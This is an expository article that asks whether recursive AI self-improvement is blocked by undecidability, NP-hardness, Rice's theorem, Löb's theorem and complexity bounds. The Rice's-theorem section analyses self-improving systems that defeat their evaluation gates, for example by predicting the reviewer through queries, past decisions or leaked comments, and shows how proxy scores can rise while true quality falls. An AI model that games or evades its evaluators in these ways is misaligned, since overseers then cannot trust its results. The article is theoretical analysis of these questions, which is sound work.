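# Is designing better AI systems an intractable search problem?

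## What does it mean to call AI design a search problem?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. People have argued for decades about whether such a process could run for long. One argument against it, from theoretical computer science, is that finding a better AI system is a search problem too hard for any searcher, however intelligent. The argument relies on proven theorems, so its strength depends largely on what those theorems cover.

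### Candidates, score and cost

A search problem has a set of candidates, a score that ranks them, and an amount of time or other resources needed to evaluate each one. Solving it means finding a candidate that scores well enough. For someone looking for a flat, the candidates are the flats on the market, the score is how much they like each one, and each evaluation takes an afternoon.

AI design fits the description at four levels.

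| What the designer chooses | Candidates | Score | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every setting of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them | Error on training examples | One pass over a batch of examples |
| Architecture and hyperparameters | Wiring plans (the layers, their sizes, how they connect) and settings that engineers fix before training, such as the size of each training step | Quality of the network after training | One training run |
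| Training algorithm | Rules for changing the weights in response to errors | Quality of the networks that the rule produces, over several tasks | Many training runs |
| Whole program | Every possible piece of source code | How well the program does what its designer wants | No upper limit, since a program may never stop |

The levels are nested. To score an architecture, a designer first has to find good weights for it, and to score a training algorithm, the designer has to run it on several networks. The compute required therefore rises steeply. A network with twenty layers and five options for each layer has 5<sup>20</sup> possible architectures, about 95 trillion. At one hour of training each, a single machine would need about 11 billion years to try them all.

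The level of whole programs contains the other three. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI agent as one program, consisting of the trained weights and the code that runs them, and encodes the pair as a single number. Any change to the weights, prompts or code is then a move from one number to another. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes two ways of searching this space. One is brute force, which means trying every string of source code up to some length and keeping the one that comes with a proof of improvement. This is certain to find a better program if a provably better one exists within the length limit, but it is infeasible in practice. The other is for a system with some scientific competence to engineer its own replacement and test it, which is much closer to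 how people build AI now.

### Undecidable questions and NP-hard problems

A yes/no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input, even with unlimited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts how Gödel, Turing and Church disproved David Hilbert's belief that every mathematical problem was solvable in the 1930s. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Running the program gives a definite answer only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop later. Turing proved that no method works for all programs.

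The words "for all programs" matter because it is easy to see that some programs halt, such as one that prints a word and exits. We can also find out whether any given program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

Many decidable problems still can't be solved in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of splitting a number into its prime factors. Trial division always works eventually, but there are numbers of around 400 digits that nobody could plausibly factor with current computers and algorithms. Complexity theorists measure this difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. They count a problem as feasible if the number of steps grows like a polynomial, such as n<sup>3</sup>, which gives a million steps for an input of size 100. If it grows like 2<sup>n</sup>, the same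 input needs about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

The best-studied hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula built from variables that can each be true or false, for example "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)". Each bracket is a clause, and the problem is to determine whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Setting a and c to true satisfies this formula. With 300 variables there are 2<sup>300</sup> settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so trying them all is infeasible. But checking a proposed setting takes only one read through the formula. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares such problems to a jigsaw, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but only a glance to check.

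A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves all instances of an NP-hard problem quickly. Most researchers expect that none exists, but nobody has proved it. This is the open question of whether P equals NP.

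Cook and Levin's result spread to other problems through reductions. A reduction translates instances of one problem into instances of another, so that a method for the second also solves the first. For example, a formula with n clauses of three terms each can be turned into a network by drawing a triangle for each clause, labeling its corners with the clause's terms, and connecting any two corners that contradict each other, such as "a" and "not a". The formula can be satisfied exactly when the network has n corners with no line between any two of them. Each triangle can supply at most one such corner, so n corners give one term from every clause, and the lines between contradictory terms ensure that the chosen terms can all be true together. Conversely, any setting that satisfies the formula makes at least one term true in every clause, and picking one true term per clause gives n unconnected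 corners. A fast method for finding a given number of unconnected points in any network would therefore also be a fast method for satisfiability.

The online textbook OpenDSA warns that the direction of translation is easy to get backwards. Translating a new problem into satisfiability shows only one hard way to solve the new problem. To prove the new problem hard, one must translate satisfiability into it.

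The hard instances that a reduction supplies are the ones that encode formulas, here networks made of triangles with contradiction lines between them. A map of friendships or railway lines may look nothing like that. Proofs that training a neural network is NP-hard work the same way, by constructing a set of training examples that encodes a hard problem. They don't establish whether photographs or English text resemble those examples.

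### Worst case and typical case

NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst case, meaning its hardest instances. The typical case, meaning the instances that arise in practice, can be much easier, as it often is for satisfiability.

If every clause has only two terms, "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true. Once the solver sets one variable, the consequences follow in a chain, with no further guessing. If the chain runs into a contradiction, the solver tries the opposite value, and if that fails too, the formula has no solution. If the chain ends without a contradiction, every clause it touched is true, and the solver never has to revisit those choices. Good algorithms solve this version in time proportional to the length of the formula. With three terms per clause, ruling out one still leaves a choice between two, so one guess can lead to another, and the problem is NP-hard again.

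Computers solve many industrial formulas even though those formulas do not have the two-term form. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, note that modern solvers routinely handle instances from hardware verification, software analysis and planning with millions of variables and clauses. When a run of guesses ends in a contradiction, these solvers identify which guesses caused it and add a clause that forbids the combination. Researchers only partly understand why this works so well. Existing explanations include formulas that split into loosely linked clusters and a few variables that control all the rest, but Singh and colleagues find that none both fits real instances and comes with rigorous guarantees. They offer their own explanation for some formulas from circuit verification.

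Worst cases do turn up. The same satisfiability solvers fail on formulas that encode an attempt to fit n+1 pigeons into n holes without sharing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* adds that the worst case is often the more reliable measure of difficulty unless we can say fairly specifically which inputs are likely. So the claim that a problem will be easy in practice needs evidence in each domain, and the success of satisfiability solvers is no evidence about neural networks.

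The difficulty of a search can also depend on whether it must find the best solution or only a good one. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, known as the travelling-salesman problem, is NP-hard. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities and, by 2007, a route within 0.0474% of the optimum for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities. For some other problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, finding even a rough approximation is NP-hard. An AI designer only needs to find a system better than the last one, which may be far from the best possible.

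### The objection

With these terms in place, the argument against self-improvement is a short chain:

1. Designing a better AI system requires solving problem X.
2. X is hard in general, either undecidable or NP-hard.
3. So no designer, however intelligent, can solve X efficiently.
4. So self-improvement stalls.

Critics who call AI design intractable have pointed to three different problems. The first is recognising improvements. Every self-improving process needs a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change, and Rice's theorem (no program can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what programs compute) makes a perfect gate impossible in general. The second is training, or finding weights that fit the data. The third is searching designs, which means picking an architecture, a training algorithm or an entire program from an astronomical number of possibilities.

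The first line is a claim about engineering. The theorems establish only the second. The third follows only if "solve" means solving every instance exactly, and the fourth also requires partial and approximate solutions to be useless. Each value of X therefore has to pass several separate tests, and different values may fail different ones.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made several of these arguments in 2015. He applied Rice's theorem to brute-force search through programs, while granting that programs written with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem. He also argued that if P differs from NP, some classes of problem will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better approximations will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. The history of satisfiability solving is evidence against his claim about hardware. In the Time Leap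 Challenge, researchers raced twenty-year-old solvers on new computers against new solvers on twenty-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms mattered more than better machines.

Other versions come from outside academic work on self-improvement. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to them, quotes the writer Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer. Naam expects the difficulty of building a mind to rise faster than its intelligence. Myhrvold holds that some mathematical problems will always challenge computers. The essay points out that chess and Go, his own examples of machine success, are computationally hard in the way he has in mind.

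Recent academic work is more guarded. Moser and colleagues prove an impossibility result for gates in the fully general setting, then show that guarantees are possible under bounded testing. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Rice's theorem among the formal obstacles and concludes that such limits constrain recursive self-improvement but do not rule it out. Even *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey that collects impossibility theorems as warnings for AI safety, found some of them too specific, or too dependent on unstated assumptions, to apply widely.

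The search objection concerns whether a designer can turn the available computing into a better design at all, not how much computing physics allows. Yampolskiy treats the physical limits separately. The speed of light, quantum noise and gravity cap how much computing any machine can do, but he says present technology is obviously far from those caps. The search objection would limit progress much earlier.

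The success of human engineers is hard to reconcile with this argument. Undecidability and NP-hardness constrain every algorithm, and they constrain people too unless human thought does something that no computer could. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says that a proof of P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as electronic computers, and that a machine would need only better rules of thumb than ours. Yet engineers have kept producing better AI systems. Either they solved X along the way, so X was not out of reach, or they made progress without solving it, so the first line of the chain is false for everything built so far.

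Anyone who raises the objection against machines has to identify a difference between the machine and the engineer. Arguments from self-reference try to identify one, since an engineer does not have to prove theorems about her own source code. Another reply is that people have been solving the easy instances and the hard ones lie ahead. This may be true, but no hardness theorem shows it. It is a prediction about how quickly improvements get harder to find, and the evidence for it has to come from the record of AI research.

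## Does Rice's theorem make better AI systems unrecognisable?

If no gate could tell better AI systems from worse ones, even many good proposals would be useless. Critics who see this as the obstacle rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about how much anyone can learn about a program by analysing its text.

### The theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which output a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can take the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether that program has the property.

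Sorting every list correctly is a property of this kind, because two programs that give the same outputs both have it or both lack it. Being under a thousand lines long is a different kind of property, which a program can check by counting lines.

The proof turns a method for recognising the property into a method for solving the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible. Let the property be playing chess at grandmaster level, and suppose that a program R can tell whether any given program has it. We also have a program G that plays at this level. To find out whether an arbitrary program A halts on a given input, we write a new program T, which runs A on that input, discards the result, and then plays chess exactly as G does. T plays like G if A halts and never makes a move if A runs forever, so running R on the text of T would show whether A halts. This would work for every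 A and every input, so R can't exist.

The same construction works for any non-trivial property that a program running forever without output lacks. If that program has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property.

The proof also shows what the hard cases look like. Suppose A searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Then T plays chess only if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is false, so nobody today can say whether T is a chess program. An engineer would reject T anyway, because it would not make a move in its first test game.

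Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for sets of numbers that a program can list. He concluded that no general method can get any information about such a set from the program that lists it, and added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." He also proved that the problem remains even for programs that always halt. Running such a program shows its output for one input, but a question about all its outputs covers infinitely many inputs.

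### Searching through all programs

Yampolskiy applied the theorem to brute-force search, writing that it is impossible to test whether an arbitrarily chosen program has a non-trivial property "such as being very intelligent", and that a searcher needs such tests to evaluate redesigned code.

Read literally, this is stronger than the theorem. Rice ruled out a single method that works for every program, but there may still be some method for each particular program. Fox (2024) stresses the same distinction in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*.

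Rice's theorem doesn't rule out brute-force search either, because that search keeps only programs that come with a proof of improvement. Checking a proof line by line always finishes, so the searcher never has to classify an arbitrary program. It can discard every program that lacks a proof, including chess programs that wait for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The search is infeasible because there are too many strings to check.

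Yampolskiy's concession about programs written with a specific goal in mind makes sense because a designer can choose a form that is easy to check, and usually starts from a system that already works. He thinks other difficulties remain, such as comparing two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker. This is a real problem, but it would exist even if we knew everything about how both systems behave.

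### A candidate that is good only if rejected

The concession assumes that the designer wants the evaluation to go well. A self-improving system might instead produce programs whose behaviour depends on the evaluation. Moser and colleagues model this case and define the recognition problem precisely.

J(p) is the true quality of a program p. J may be impossible to compute, because quality can depend on what p does over unlimited time. The gate V takes the current program p and a proposal q, and must always halt, returning 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. V is sound if it accepts only improvements, meaning that V(p,q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p). It is complete if it accepts every improvement, meaning that J(q) > J(p) implies V(p,q) = 1. A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but Theorem 1 is that, for a very simple J, no gate is both.

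The score in the theorem is 1 if a program halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it is 0. The current program p outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. The proposal q does the following on input 0:

1. It runs the gate V on the pair (p, q).
2. If V accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects, q outputs 1.

To do this, q needs access to its own text. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that for any recipe of this kind, there is a program that applies it to its own text. V always halts, so it must either accept or reject q. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

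The argument works for any score J that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result for gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Beyond the theorem, they give an explicit candidate that defeats a given gate, which they regard as a formal counterpart of AI systems that exploit their evaluators.

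*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses the same trick against verifiers that may decline to answer. If such a verifier never makes a false claim, the self-referential program has the property, but the verifier can't confirm it.

A self-improving process loses very little when a sound gate rejects q, though. The score of q is then 1, but a one-line program that prints 1 gets the same score and a sound gate can easily accept it, so the better score is still available. More generally, for any given improvement there is some sound gate that accepts it, because a programmer could write the old and new programs into the gate by hand. The theorem rules out a single sound gate that accepts every improvement.

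### Picking from a list, and tossing coins

A self-improving process might not need to judge every proposal, only to find one improvement in a list whenever the list contains one. In Theorem 2, Moser and colleagues show that no searcher can do this correctly for every list if it must always halt, either by returning an item from the list or by reporting that it found nothing. This holds even when the searcher can read the code of the program that generates the list.

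The list on which a given searcher fails starts with a program q, and every later entry is the current program p, which scores 0. On input 0, q computes what the searcher returns for this list, then outputs 0 if the answer is q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement on p. If it returns p, that is no improvement either. If it reports that it found nothing, q scores 1, so the searcher has missed an improvement.

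The proof works only if nothing else on the list is of value. If the second entry were a plain program that prints 1, a searcher could correctly return it. A research team, or an AI model that suggests changes to code, usually produces many different proposals, and the search can succeed by recognising just one good one.

Many real gates use randomness, for example by testing a system on a random sample of tasks. Proposition 1 covers gates that err with probability at most 1/3 on every pair of programs. Suppose such a gate exists and halts whatever the results of its coin tosses. Then for any given pair there is a maximum number of tosses. If the maximum is 20, there are about a million possible sequences. An ordinary program can run the gate on every sequence and accept the proposal if at least half of the runs accept it. The majority is always right because the gate errs on at most a third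 of the sequences. The ordinary program would then be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

This result requires the low error rate to hold on every pair, including pairs built to defeat the gate, so it does not rule out a gate that errs on 1% of the proposals engineers actually submit.

### Gates that miss some improvements

Soundness alone is achievable in a useful form, because a gate can require each proposal to come with a proof that it is an improvement, and check the proof mechanically. For example, the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

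Moser and colleagues show that every such gate misses infinitely many improvements. With the score from Theorem 1, confirming that q beats p includes confirming that p never outputs 1 on input 0. If p is still running, it may never be possible to confirm this. Therefore, no program can list all the true improvements. But a program can list everything that a proof-checking gate accepts, so the gate must miss some. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could complete the list by adding them, which is impossible.

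A process can miss infinitely many improvements and still improve forever. Suppose a program's score is the number it prints, and a gate accepts only changes from one program of the form "print k" to another with a larger k. This gate is sound, but it rejects every program written in any other form, including infinitely many that print larger numbers. It still accepts "print 2" after "print 1", then "print 3", and so on without end. AI systems are nothing like these programs, but the example shows that improvement need not stop just because no gate is perfect. Whether it stops depends on how many of the available improvements a real gate accepts, which the theorems do not determine.

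Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a stated range of tasks and stated resource limits. It argues that being an AGI is a non-trivial property of behaviour, so no computable procedure can certify it soundly and completely, and that self-improvement schemes which rely on a system certifying its own AGI status are ill-posed. This may be right about a scheme that needs a perfect certificate of generality, but a process that only has to find out whether version 8 does better than version 7 on the tasks at hand doesn't need one.

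### Time limits

Fox asks us to imagine a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. Its answers might be impressive, but the delay would plausibly affect how intelligent we thought it was. Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, and speed is not one of them, since adding pointless loops to a program slows it down without changing its outputs.

Fox calls any collection of machines a trait. A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, but it doesn't apply to syntactic traits. A non-trivial trait that requires a machine to finish within some time limit is always syntactic, because adding pointless loops can push a machine past the limit without changing the function it computes. Fox conjectures that intelligence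 is such a trait. If so, Rice's theorem can't show that intelligence is undecidable, and Fox considers it unproven whether it is.

He makes a similar argument against Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that no one can decide whether an arbitrary machine is safely contained. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. It would compute the same function as a machine that never wrote the secret, but someone watching its memory could learn the secret. If containment includes preventing such leaks, it depends on how a machine works as well as on what it outputs.

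A question can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. Fox's example is the trait of having a given number of internal states and halting on every input. The number of states makes the trait syntactic, but the halting requirement keeps it undecidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that alignment properties of a fully general AI are undecidable, and says that structural properties are decidable and fall outside the theorem. Its example, a limit of 100 states, is decidable, but Fox's trait shows that some properties that depend on how a machine is built are not.

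Time limits alone have a similar weakness. They let us settle each input by running the program until the limit, but there may be infinitely many inputs. So Fox's argument rules out one proof of undecidability but doesn't provide a decision procedure.

Moser and colleagues give one in Theorem 3 by also limiting the tests and the proposals. Their searcher runs each program on a fixed test for at most T steps. It considers at most B proposals and limits the time for generating each one. It scores the current program, works through the proposals, and returns the first that scores higher, or reports that there is none. It always halts. Any program it returns is better on the bounded score, and if the list contains a better proposal and every proposal arrives in time, it will return one. This is just exhaustive testing, which takes about a billion steps for a thousand proposals at a million steps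 each.

The self-referential candidate no longer works under these rules. To predict what the searcher will return, it would have to run the searcher, which runs many programs for up to T steps each and so takes more than T steps in total. The candidate would run out of time and score 0. The limits can grow with the programs, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

For agents that act over many steps, Moser and colleagues prove a similar result under stricter assumptions. The agent must have finitely many possible actions and observations and a limit on computing per step, and the probabilities and rewards must be fractions that a program can calculate. The expected reward is then a finite sum, but with ten possible observations at each of 100 steps, it covers up to 10<sup>100</sup> histories, so in practice an evaluator can only run a sample.

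All these guarantees concern the bounded score, and a series of accepted updates can raise that score while true quality falls. This problem is serious but unrelated to undecidability.

### Checking a fixed network

Unlike a general program, a trained network without memory or tools carries out the same fixed list of arithmetic operations for every input, so it always halts. If there are only finitely many inputs, as with digital images of a given size, we could in principle answer any question about its behaviour by running it on all of them, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. But the number of inputs can be enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10<sup>4699</sup> different texts of 1,000 fragments.

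There are better methods than trying every input, but no known method is fast for all networks. To see why, consider a network built from a satisfiability formula, with one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, the network has a rectified linear unit, a standard component of neural networks, that outputs max(0, 1 − s), where s is the number of true terms in the clause. The unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the network's output, the sum of these units, is the number of false clauses. The claim that this output is always at least 1 is then true exactly when no setting of the variables satisfies the formula. A fast way to check such claims for all networks would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, which makes the checking problem NP-hard.

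In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved a hardness result of this kind for networks with continuous inputs. They also presented a tool that could still prove properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 such units. Later tools handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether a small change to an image can change the network's label for it.

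How hard it is to check an alignment property depends on the type of system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which process each input in a single pass, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. According to the paper, some restricted systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

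An AI agent that writes files and runs code is closer to the second kind of system. Any physical computer has finite memory, so even the agent's behaviour is decidable in principle, but there are too many possible memory contents for this to be useful in practice.

NP-hardness is a bigger problem for safety guarantees than for finding improvements. A guarantee that a network never gives a dangerous answer must hold for every input, so one bad input refutes it. Judging whether a new network is better than the old one usually requires only an estimate of average performance, which researchers can get from a sample without finding the worst input.

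### What the theorems forbid

Rice's theorem and the results of Moser and colleagues rule out a gate that always halts and is right about every program. The argument against self-improvement also assumes that designers can't make progress without such a gate, which is false, because AI engineers have made progress without ever having one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give their own proof that improvement is undecidable in general, but their review of existing self-improving systems finds that builders have replaced proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark tests.

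The theorems leave open how often an imperfect gate errs on the proposals it actually receives. The error rate may rise as AI systems write more of the proposals themselves. The candidate in Theorem 1 has to determine what the gate will decide, and Moser and colleagues describe how a proposer in a real system could do this by querying the reviewer directly, learning from earlier decisions or reading leaked comments. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists, and a proposer with enough feedback may learn to predict the gate's decisions.

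Moser and colleagues also point out that their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate isn't a computable procedure. But unless human thought goes beyond what computers can do, the person and the gate together amount to a program, and some candidate defeats them too. To build that candidate, a proposer would have to predict the person's decision, which is much harder than running a copy of the gate's code.

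## Do theorems about self-reference stop a program from improving itself?

Unlike a human engineer, a program that rewrites itself has to judge its successor with the reasoning it is about to change, and that successor will make the later rewrites. Several theorems limit what a program can prove about itself or gain by rewriting itself. Critics of self-improvement have used them to explain why a machine would get stuck where engineers did not.

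### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a proof-based program that rewrites itself. The computer's initial software has two parts. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs.

The proof searcher works from axioms built into the program. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what resources each action uses, which inputs count as rewards, and what the designer knows about the environment, which may be only a range of possibilities. They also include arithmetic, probability theory, the initial contents of the memory (including the program's own text), and a utility function, usually the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life.

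The searcher builds a proof line by line, using a few fixed instructions such as "add an axiom" or "apply this rule of inference to these two lines". None of them can add an invalid line, so every finished proof is correct. The searcher also keeps a candidate rewrite, which runs only if the proof ends with the statement that switching to it at a given time has higher utility than continuing the present program. The rewrite may then replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

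Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", in a narrow sense. Continuing with the present program includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so a proof that switching beats continuing also shows that switching beats waiting. But the comparison covers only what the present program would go on to find, so it leaves out any far better program that the present one would never have found. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, and its guarantee applies to the real world only as far as the axioms describe it accurately.

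Proof search takes a lot of computation. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of the running time that shrinks with the program's length. The search needs at most a constant times as many steps as the right proof-writing program. Complexity theorists normally ignore constants, but this one is about 10<sup>30</sup> if there are ten possible instructions and the right program is 30 instructions long. A computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would then need about 30,000 years for each step that the right program takes.

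Schmidhuber answers that the machine can also rewrite the searcher, which reduces the constant. However, the slow searcher has to find the first proof that justifies a rewrite. Some proofs may be short, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the negligible time needed to change it. When an improvement has no proof, the machine has to ignore it. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much without a proof either. That is hard to reconcile with engineering practice, where people adopt changes because they did well in tests.

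Current systems named after the Gödel machine have dropped its proofs, as have the other systems that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmarks instead. So does the system that Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues present in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine.

### Löb's theorem and the trust problem

Even if proofs took little computation to find, a program that acts on proofs would have trouble approving a successor that does the same. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

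Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs. Löb showed that T can prove the conditional "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that T also proves, although it seems reasonable for T to accept the conditional for every P. If T proved the conditional for a false statement such as 0 = 1, T would also prove 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If T proves S, then P." Gödel's methods guarantee that T can express such a sentence.

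1. Suppose T proves S. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so T can also prove that it proves S. Together with S, this gives P. So if T proves S, T proves P, and T can carry out this argument itself.
2. We assumed that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combining this with step 1, T proves "if T proves S, then P".
3. But that sentence is S, so T has proved S.
4. By step 1, T proves P.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents. Imagine an agent that takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Before it builds a more capable agent that follows the same rule, it has to prove that whatever the new agent does will be safe. It knows that the new agent will act only when T proves an action safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, it would have to prove in T that whatever T proves is true, which Löb's theorem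 rules out if T is consistent. It could work out in advance which actions are safe, but then it would be making the new agent's decisions itself, and there would be little point in building a better one.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to agents that approve successors like themselves, which approve further successors, as in a repeating pattern of tiles. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't affirm the soundness of its own reasoning even before the change, so the successor's greater intelligence is not the cause of the problem.

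One remedy is for the first agent to use a stronger system, T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can only approve one that uses something weaker. An agent that starts with ten such axioms stacked can approve a chain of ten successors, each with less deductive power than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions of infinite sequences in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

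Too much trust causes a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and may wait whenever it can prove that its successor will press it. If every agent trusts the next one, they all wait and nobody presses the button. Yampolskiy lists this as an obstacle to self-modification, since a system could put off a beneficial change forever. The paradox relies on the agent losing nothing by waiting. A machine that collects rewards at every step will usually lose something by making a useful change late.

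Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three standard principles about knowledge or belief and shows that many common models of agents become inconsistent once their sentences can refer to themselves. It then proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle and still give a plausible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

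Another way out is to use probabilities. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied systems that assign probabilities to statements, including statements about those same probabilities. Under their reflection principle, if a system gives a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it gives probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between a and b.

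To see how this avoids contradiction, let S be the sentence "the system gives S a probability below 1/2". If the probability were below 1/2, the system would be certain of that, and so would give S probability 1. If it were above 1/2, the system would be certain that S is false and give it probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. The system can then be certain that its probability for S is between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 1/2, but not whether it is below 1/2.

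Christiano and colleagues proved that an assignment of probabilities with this property exists. No program can compute such an assignment, because it would have to give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every statement that contradicts the axioms. The system also can't be certain that it obeys the principle. If it were certain that it obeyed both the principle and the laws of probability, it could follow the argument in the last paragraph and conclude that S has probability exactly 1/2. It would then be certain that S is false and give it probability 0 rather than 1/2. So a parent system still can't be certain that a child of the same design has the property that made the design trustworthy.

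Yampolskiy writes that a system must be able to assert its own soundness to verify that modified versions keep its original goal. This is true if verification means a proof that covers every decision the new version will ever make. But even a system that demands proofs can improve itself in some ways without such a guarantee. For example, it can replace a subroutine with a faster one after proving only that both give the same answers.

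A system that accepts successors on the basis of evidence doesn't face the obstacle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AI's recent successes came after the field moved from logic to statistical learning. It adds that a proof about the outside world depends on assumed probabilities, so such a proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Like the agent, mathematicians can't prove that their own methods are sound, yet they train students who go on to surpass them. The obstacle is much more serious for anyone who wants a guarantee that a long chain of successors will keep the original goals.

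### How much a closed system can gain

Another objection relies not on proofs but on algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which *Complexity and Intelligence* defines as the size of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. A million characters of "ababab..." have low complexity, because a short program can print "ab" 500,000 times. A million coin flips almost always have high complexity, because a program usually has to store nearly all of the sequence to reproduce it.

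Matt Mahoney applied this idea to a program that writes an improved program, which writes another, and so on, with no outside input. We can reproduce the program after n rewrites from the first program, a short instruction to keep running each program to get the next one, and the number n, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits to write in binary. So the complexity of the nth program exceeds the length of the first by at most about log<sub>2</sub> n bits, plus a small constant. For a million rewrites, log<sub>2</sub> n is about 20. Yampolskiy infers from this that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice.

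He also repeats a stronger claim, that a machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, which is false. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc, in which a machine makes copies of itself and raises a model number by one each time. There are infinitely many different copies but only finitely many machines no more complex than the first, so some copies must be more complex, though they are no better at anything. This fits Mahoney's bound, because a model number around a million takes about 20 bits to write down.

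The reverse also happens, and it matters more for AI. A short program can play perfect chess by examining every possible line of play to the end, but it would take far too long to be useful. Improving a chess program mostly means getting it to find good moves in a reasonable time. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules and random settings, played against itself, and went on to beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. If its random numbers had come from a formula, a short program could have reproduced every stage of its training, so its complexity would barely have risen even though its chess improved enormously.

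Mahoney's bound therefore limits only gains in algorithmic complexity. This measure ignores running time, so a program can become a million times faster, or better organised, without becoming more complex in this sense. Mahoney himself posted an example of recursive self-improvement in 2008, which he called "rather trivial".

The bound also applies only to closed systems. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, wanted a model of self-improvement that by definition excludes agents receiving external information on how to improve, as well as selection by an outside measure of fitness. Real AI systems, however, take in text, test results and experimental data. Running a new version on 1,000 outside tasks and recording which it passes can supply up to 1,000 bits of information, about fifty times as much as a million closed rewrites.

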